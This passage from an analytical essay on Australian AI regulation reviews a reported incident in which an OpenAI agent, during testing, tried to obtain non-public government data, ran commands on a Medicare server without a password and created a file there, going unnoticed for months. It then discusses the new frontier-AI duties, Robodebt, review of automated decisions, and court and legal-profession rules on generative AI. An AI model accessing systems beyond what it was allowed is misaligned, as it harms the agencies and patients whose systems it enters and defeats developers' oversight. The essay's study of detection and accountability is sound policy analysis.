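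The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

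Documents tabled in Parliament show how long it took for the news to reach the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal at about 4 to 5 am, which was still 18 June in the United States. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. |
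| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability. |

The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor.

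The breach was clearly not detected promptly. The government learned of it 83 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI reported it. The Law Society's condition concerned significant harm, and this harm was apparently small. But nothing in the sequence of events suggests that anyone would have noticed sooner if the agent had taken medical records, so the case is still evidence against relying on detection.

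Money would probably be an adequate remedy for what did happen, since the main costs were investigation, repairs and staff time. It would be a poor remedy for the exposure of medical records, because nobody can make published information private again.

It is doubtful whether the conditions on penalties and recovery held. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges for that reason, Albanese did not answer directly. OpenAI has plenty of money and admitted that the agent was its own, so Shavell's problems of insolvency and untraceable harm did not arise in the usual way, but there may have been no penalty available.

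OpenAI's role in reporting the breach also complicates the "detect and respond" approach. If only the company knows about a harm and will have to pay once others find out, larger penalties give it a stronger reason to conceal it. The law can counter this by penalising concealment even more heavily, or by reducing penalties for companies that report early. The Law Society relied on transparency to make detection likely, but did not discuss this conflict.

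Product stewardship does not fit the case very well either. It covers the parties between an original developer and a final supplier. The developer could be accountable as the first party in a supply chain, but the harm here occurred before a supply chain existed. OpenAI had not supplied this experimental model to anyone in Australia, and no Australian business had chosen it, assessed it or put an AI gatekeeper in charge of it.

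### The duties and regulator of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced six duties for companies developing frontier AI and a regulator to enforce them. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists the duties. Some control AI in advance, while others help the authorities detect harm and respond to it.

| Duty on the company | Type of measure |
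|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Advance control |
| Identify and reduce major risks from its models | Advance control |
| Notify the government of incidents | Detect and respond |
| Allow independent assessment of its models | Mainly advance control, although assessors could also find problems in models already in use |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | Advance control, with disclosure that may help detection |
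| Adapt to changes in standards and rules as technology develops | Neither; it keeps the other duties current |

Only the notification duty and the regulator's power to impose "significant" penalties clearly belong to the detect-and-respond approach. The incidents that companies must report include misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The penalties differ somewhat from those the Law Society described, because the regulator could impose them for breaching a duty, such as by refusing an independent assessment, even if nobody had been harmed. This avoids much of the difficulty in the lender example, where the company paid only if someone detected the harm and won a case. None of the six duties provides compensation for people harmed by AI.

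A duty to notify would have solved only part of the Medicare problem. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least another 29 before it told Services Australia. A deadline that started when the company became aware of an incident would have shortened the second period but not the first. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its agents to shorten the first, which would come under the duty to maintain security controls. The government would also have needed a better reporting channel than an inbox that staff checked once a day.

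A company that met these duties could still develop and sell any model, so the duties do not directly contradict the Law Society's preference for avoiding prohibitions. They go further than incentives, because the law would require security controls and outside assessment whether or not a company thought them worth the cost. The Medicare breach supports such requirements for frontier developers, at least while detection depends so heavily on the developers themselves. It is weaker evidence about a retailer's recruitment software, which raises different risks and would fall outside these duties.

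The Government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would combine the two approaches, because prosecution would follow a harm but the court would examine the company's earlier precautions. Another was to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time. EconoTimes noted that this recommendation created no duty and set no starting date. The ministers went further in their announcement and promised to legislate, but the duties were not yet law in early December 2026.

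Much depends on details that the Government has not settled. It announced penalties without specifying them, and The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) described its difficulty in punishing poor safety without discouraging investment. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the independent assessments and how anyone would know they were capable. The standards would apply to all frontier companies wanting to operate in Australia, so the regulator's influence would come partly from the value of the Australian market. It would have less influence over a foreign developer with no business there, even though that developer's agent could still reach an Australian server, as in June.

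## Automated decisions, access to justice and legal practice

Compensation and penalties do little for people who cannot tell that a decision about them was wrong. The Law Society's 2023 letter discusses whether people can find out how an automated system reached a decision about them and then challenge it. This is one part of access to justice, although the letter does not use that phrase. The letter's example of automated decision-making is Robodebt, an unlawful federal scheme for claiming debts from people who had received welfare payments.

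### How Robodebt worked

From 2015 to 2019 Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits, compared the fortnightly incomes people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, its system often spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would count A$500 as income for every fortnight she was on benefits and calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

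In November 2019 the Commonwealth conceded in the Federal Court that averages like this were not enough to establish a debt. Justice Bernard Murphy later put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. Producing these claims did not require AI, since the central error was a division by 26.

The Law Society of New South Wales wrote that, throughout the scheme, Centrelink had restricted access to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, freedom of information and merits review (in which a tribunal decides the case afresh). It thought independent review could have improved the service and reduced the harm.

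This is somewhat simplified, because people could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of them won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, found that averaging did not prove a debt. The Government neither appealed nor applied his reasoning to other people's debts, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The right to review therefore helped some individuals but did not stop the scheme.

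The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported on 7 July 2023. The Law Society of NSW's letter, dated ten days later, does not cite the report. Recommendation 17.1 was that the Commonwealth consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People would have a clear path to review, departments would explain on their websites how the automation worked, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The Law Society's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025) quotes this recommendation in full. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias. Such a body might have dealt with the weakness in individual appeals, because it could have examined the averaging formula itself.

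### Notice, explanation and review

The Law Society's proposals overlapped with recommendation 17.1. It wanted people to know when and how automated decision-making significantly affected them, and to keep full access to review, the ombudsman and freedom of information, even if a decision was only partly automated. In its section on automated decisions, it did not propose an auditor like the one in recommendation 17.2.

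The most specific proposal was that a tool making a discretionary decision should produce an output report that the affected person could question and check for errors, instead of raw data that only an expert could interpret. The Law Society linked this to the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendation that people have a right to reasons for automated decisions.

An output report would have been very useful in Robodebt. If the woman in the example had seen a page showing A$500 of income in each fortnight, she could have spotted the mistake at once. However, the Law Society proposed the report for discretionary decisions. Legislation largely fixes how income affects a welfare payment, so the proposal, read literally, might not have covered Robodebt, its main example.

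In October 2023, three months after the letter, the Law Society itself wrote to the New South Wales Parliament that many systems cannot be usefully explained. Suppose an agency uses a more complicated system, such as one based on machine learning, to decide which families get a place in a support programme. The report could list the information the system used, so a mother could correct a wrong address or a missing child. But the agency might not be able to tell her why the system ranked her family below another, and a plausible explanation could be inaccurate.

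The letter does not make clear whether the output report would be a strict condition or whether agencies would only have to explain as much as they could. A strict condition would bar agencies from using tools of this kind for discretionary decisions. That may be right for decisions about benefits or housing, but it would be an advance restriction, which the Law Society generally wanted to avoid. If agencies only had to explain what they could, people would have the least help with the systems they found hardest to understand.

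Human review partly avoids this problem. A reviewer who looks at the mother's circumstances afresh can reach a better decision without knowing how the software produced the first one. But review corrects only the cases that people bring, so someone still has to test the system as a whole.

### A higher standard for government

The Law Society wanted government to be a model user of AI and saw merit in considering a national version of the NSW AI Assurance Framework, which state agencies use to identify risks as they design, build and use AI. In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for assuring AI in government, similar to the proposal. The NSW framework has since become the NSW AI Assessment Framework.

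Robodebt suggests a limit to such frameworks. In 2014, before the scheme began, federal officials had internal legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. An agency that goes ahead despite its own lawyers' advice may do the same with its own risk assessment, so it matters a good deal whether anyone outside the agency sees the assessment's result.

The Law Society came closer to dealing with this in January 2025, when it wrote to the Law Council about the Attorney-General's Department's consultation on automated decisions. It suggested that the legal advice accompanying new policy proposals to Cabinet might have to address whether any automated system was lawful. It also wanted independent experts to review important systems regularly and whenever they changed significantly. An independent regulator, such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman, should have enough resources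 to oversee these systems, it said, so that journalists and academics would not have to find the problems.

New South Wales also had reason to be wary of relying on agencies. The state Ombudsman had investigated automation in government after concerns about the legality of a Revenue NSW system for garnishee orders, which collect debts directly from people's bank accounts or wages. The Ombudsman's second report, published in March 2024, mapped automated decision-making across the state's public sector. Some agencies surveyed for it described their systems so vaguely that the descriptions were almost meaningless.

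In its January 2025 letter, the Law Society of NSW also asked for stronger safeguards for individual decisions than it had before. It wanted a right to internal and external review of every automated decision, with a human reviewer who could override the system. Agencies would have to tell people about the automation when they applied and again when they received the result, without waiting for a freedom of information request. People with urgent matters, such as housing and social security payments, would be able to talk to a person. Contracts with software suppliers would have to allow disclosure to the people affected and to anyone reviewing the decision, because a supplier's confidentiality claim could otherwise defeat the right of review.

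These are better safeguards than the output report alone, but they would cost more because a single system can make thousands of decisions a day, and each would carry a right to human review. The expense may be modest if most decisions are correct and few people challenge them. If many are wrong, the number of requests for review would at least indicate a problem.

### Reform since the Royal Commission

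The Government accepted all the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle, but has been slow to carry out this part. In July 2026, three years after the Commission reported, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* still listed a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies as something to develop. The Attorney-General was to lead the work, and the announcement set no deadline.

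A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include information about certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must state the kinds of personal information and decisions involved, and distinguish decisions the program makes alone from those it contributes to.

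For example, a bank that uses software to refuse loans would have to disclose this in its policy, but would not have to tell an applicant that the software had refused her, or why. The Law Society thought the duty was unlikely to inform people sufficiently, and pointed out that they still had no right to request meaningful information about how an organisation had reached a substantially automated decision. The new duty may be more useful to journalists, advocates and regulators, who can read many policies to find out which organisations to question.

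### Guidance for solicitors

A person who wants to challenge a decision may need a lawyer, and lawyers now use AI too. The Law Society published its first AI guide for solicitors on 14 November 2023, four months after the letter. In 2024 its president, Brett McGrath, convened a taskforce on AI and the profession, according to the society's *New AI tech regulation doesn't need a new wheel*.

The current version, the Law Society of NSW's *A solicitor's guide to responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2026), mostly applies existing professional duties to new tools. Solicitors must understand a tool before they use it, check its output and supervise junior staff who rely on it. They should not put confidential client information into a public system, which the guide compares to placing it in the public domain. They should not ask AI to confirm its own sources either. In the American case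 *Mata v Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real, and it wrongly said they were.

The guide also describes an Australian case in which a junior solicitor, working remotely without the original materials, relied on Google Scholar for footnotes. Most of the reports and papers she cited did not exist or were cited incorrectly. The court found that poor supervision contributed to the error. The case is useful because a firm that banned chatbots could still make the same mistake.

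The Law Society thought AI could make legal services more affordable, especially high-volume, repetitive work. The part of the guide about costs may matter most to clients. If a firm bills by the hour and AI halves the time it takes to prepare a contract, the bill should reflect the saving. Clients would have difficulty checking that it does, because they rarely know how long the task would otherwise have taken. Firms that charge fixed fees might also keep more of the saving, at least until competitors lower their prices.

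In December 2024 the Law Society of NSW, Legal Practice Board of Western Australia and Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner issued a joint statement on solicitors' use of AI. They recommended limiting AI to lower-risk tasks that are easy to verify, such as drafting a polite email, and prohibiting it for others, such as translating advice into another language. They also said firms should record how they use AI and tell clients who ask. The regulators wrote that AI tools based on language models "cannot reason, understand, or advise". That claim already looks dated, but the duty to verify does not depend on it, because solicitors are equally responsible for the work of junior colleagues, who can reason.

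### Court rules on generative AI

The New South Wales courts went further than professional guidance. The Supreme Court's practice note on generative AI took effect on 3 February 2025, and the District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it from the same day. The Local Court followed on 12 January 2026, according to its *Practice Note* (2026).

The Law Society welcomed the practice note when the Supreme Court first issued it in November 2024. The Law Society's *Use of artificial intelligence in the Federal Court of Australia* (June 2025) placed the note at the strict end of a range and the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines, which encouraged voluntary disclosure, at the other end. The Law Society said its members favoured a hybrid, with general principles for most uses and specific disclosure rules for evidence, such as affidavits and expert reports. This resembles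 the principles-based legislation it proposed in 2023, with more precise duties where an error could do the most damage.

The Federal Court of Australia adopted a position quite close to this in April 2026. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) sets general expectations and requires disclosure in particular circumstances. The Court had consulted widely, so the resemblance does not show that it followed the Law Society.

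| Material | NSW Supreme Court | Federal Court |
|---|---|---|
| Written submissions | AI may help, but the author must verify in the document that references exist, are accurate and are relevant. AI alone cannot do the checking. | AI may help, but the person responsible must have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the argument. |
| Affidavits and witness statements | AI must not generate the content, and the document must state that it did not. | The document must reflect the witness's own knowledge, and must disclose any AI used to summarise or analyse information the witness relied on. |
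| Expert reports | The expert needs the court's permission before using AI to draft the content. | The opinion and reasoning must be the expert's own, with the same duty to disclose. |
| Documents that the law protects or a court compelled someone to produce | People may enter them only into a controlled system that does not train on them. | Existing restrictions apply, and even a closed system may breach them if someone reuses the output for another purpose. |

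The difference matters most for witnesses. Suppose an injured worker with limited English dictates an account of his accident and asks a chatbot to put it into clear sentences. This would probably breach the Supreme Court's practice note, which prohibits using AI to rephrase a witness's evidence but does not apply to tools that only translate or correct grammar. In the Federal Court he could probably use the chatbot if the statement still reflected his own recollection, but he might have to disclose that he had used it if the changes could affect how the Court used his evidence.

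There is good reason for the stricter rule, since a small change of wording can make a witness sound more certain than he is. But a solicitor who drafts an affidavit can do the same, and courts have long accepted lawyers' help with drafting. The New South Wales rule is therefore harder on people who cannot pay for that help.

The Supreme Court of NSW may change its approach. Its *Use of Generative AI* (2025) announced a review in November 2025, and the note was still under review on 9 June 2026, according to a list of Australian rules of that date in the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence*.

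The Law Society had asked for Australia's chief justices to consider standard rules for all courts, but the same list shows that Queensland, South Australia, Western Australia and the federal courts all have their own documents. Victoria has replaced its guidelines with a practice note that includes possible sanctions for lawyers who cite unverified AI output (Carolino, 2026, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*). The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt appeals, has also adopted its own direction. Lawyers who breach their professional obligations there may face regulatory action (Carolino, 2026, *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings*).

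### Workers without lawyers at the Fair Work Commission

Many parties before the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for employment disputes, do not have lawyers. Its president, Justice Hatcher, reported unprecedented growth in its workload, particularly in unfair dismissal claims. He said generative AI had driven this growth and could encourage weak claims by giving people unrealistic predictions of success and compensation.

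The Commission published a draft guidance note in March 2026. Under the draft, anyone who used generative AI to prepare a document would have to disclose this, check the document and state that they had checked it. They would also have to ensure that every case they cited existed and supported the legal position they cited it for. Witnesses could use AI, but would have to declare that their statements were based on their own knowledge.

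In its response, *Fair Work Commission Guidance Note* (2026), the Law Society of NSW supported disclosure but thought it unrealistic to expect a layperson to know what a case stands for. It warned that requiring this could obstruct access to justice, especially for people with a disability or limited English. Suppose a dismissed cleaner uses a chatbot to write her application, and it cites two earlier cases. She can probably find out whether they exist, but she may need a lawyer to tell her whether they support her claim. Without one, she might sign a statement she cannot justify or abandon her application.

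The risk is real but probably smaller than this suggests, because she could leave the cases out. An applicant mainly needs to explain what happened and why it was unfair, and the Commission knows its own case law. Clear advice that she does not have to cite cases might help her more than a different declaration.

Some of the Law Society's other suggestions would make the process harder. It wanted applicants without lawyers to link to the cases they cited, and to confirm to the best of their knowledge that the remedy they sought was available. Whether a remedy is available is also a legal question, although a link to the Commission's explanation of remedies would make it easier to answer. A better suggestion was that the Commission resume publishing detailed outcomes and compensation figures, as it did until its 2018–19 annual report. The cleaner could then compare these with the chatbot's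 prediction.

AI can also help people win. In *The Legal Profession in Transition*, a speech to legal aid lawyers, NSW Chief Justice Bell (2026) mentioned a computer science lecturer who had used AI agents to run a successful case in the Commission against lawyers. But he was concerned about a "tiered system of justice". Large firms can buy specialised tools and train their staff to use them, while legal aid services often depend on free chatbots and may not have enough people to check the output. He also said that many self-represented people in his court did not understand the AI-generated arguments they were presenting. The lecturer's success is therefore limited evidence of what the cleaner could do.

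Under section 596 of the Fair Work Act 2009, a party generally needs the Fair Work Commission's permission to have a lawyer appear. The Law Society's main proposal was that Parliament remove this requirement. It argued that lawyers could assess whether a claim had merit and advise on the likely remedy, which would reduce the number of hopeless applications.

The argument is reasonable, but the Law Society represents solicitors, who would gain paid work from the change. It had also asked for the same amendment before, and AI gave it a new reason to ask. Removing the permission requirement would not help the cleaner afford a lawyer, and her former employer might be more likely to bring one. The Commission can already grant permission where it would be unfair to refuse a lawyer to someone who cannot represent herself effectively. More funding for free legal advice before people file would address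 weak claims more directly, and the Law Society did suggest linking applicants to existing sources of legal help.
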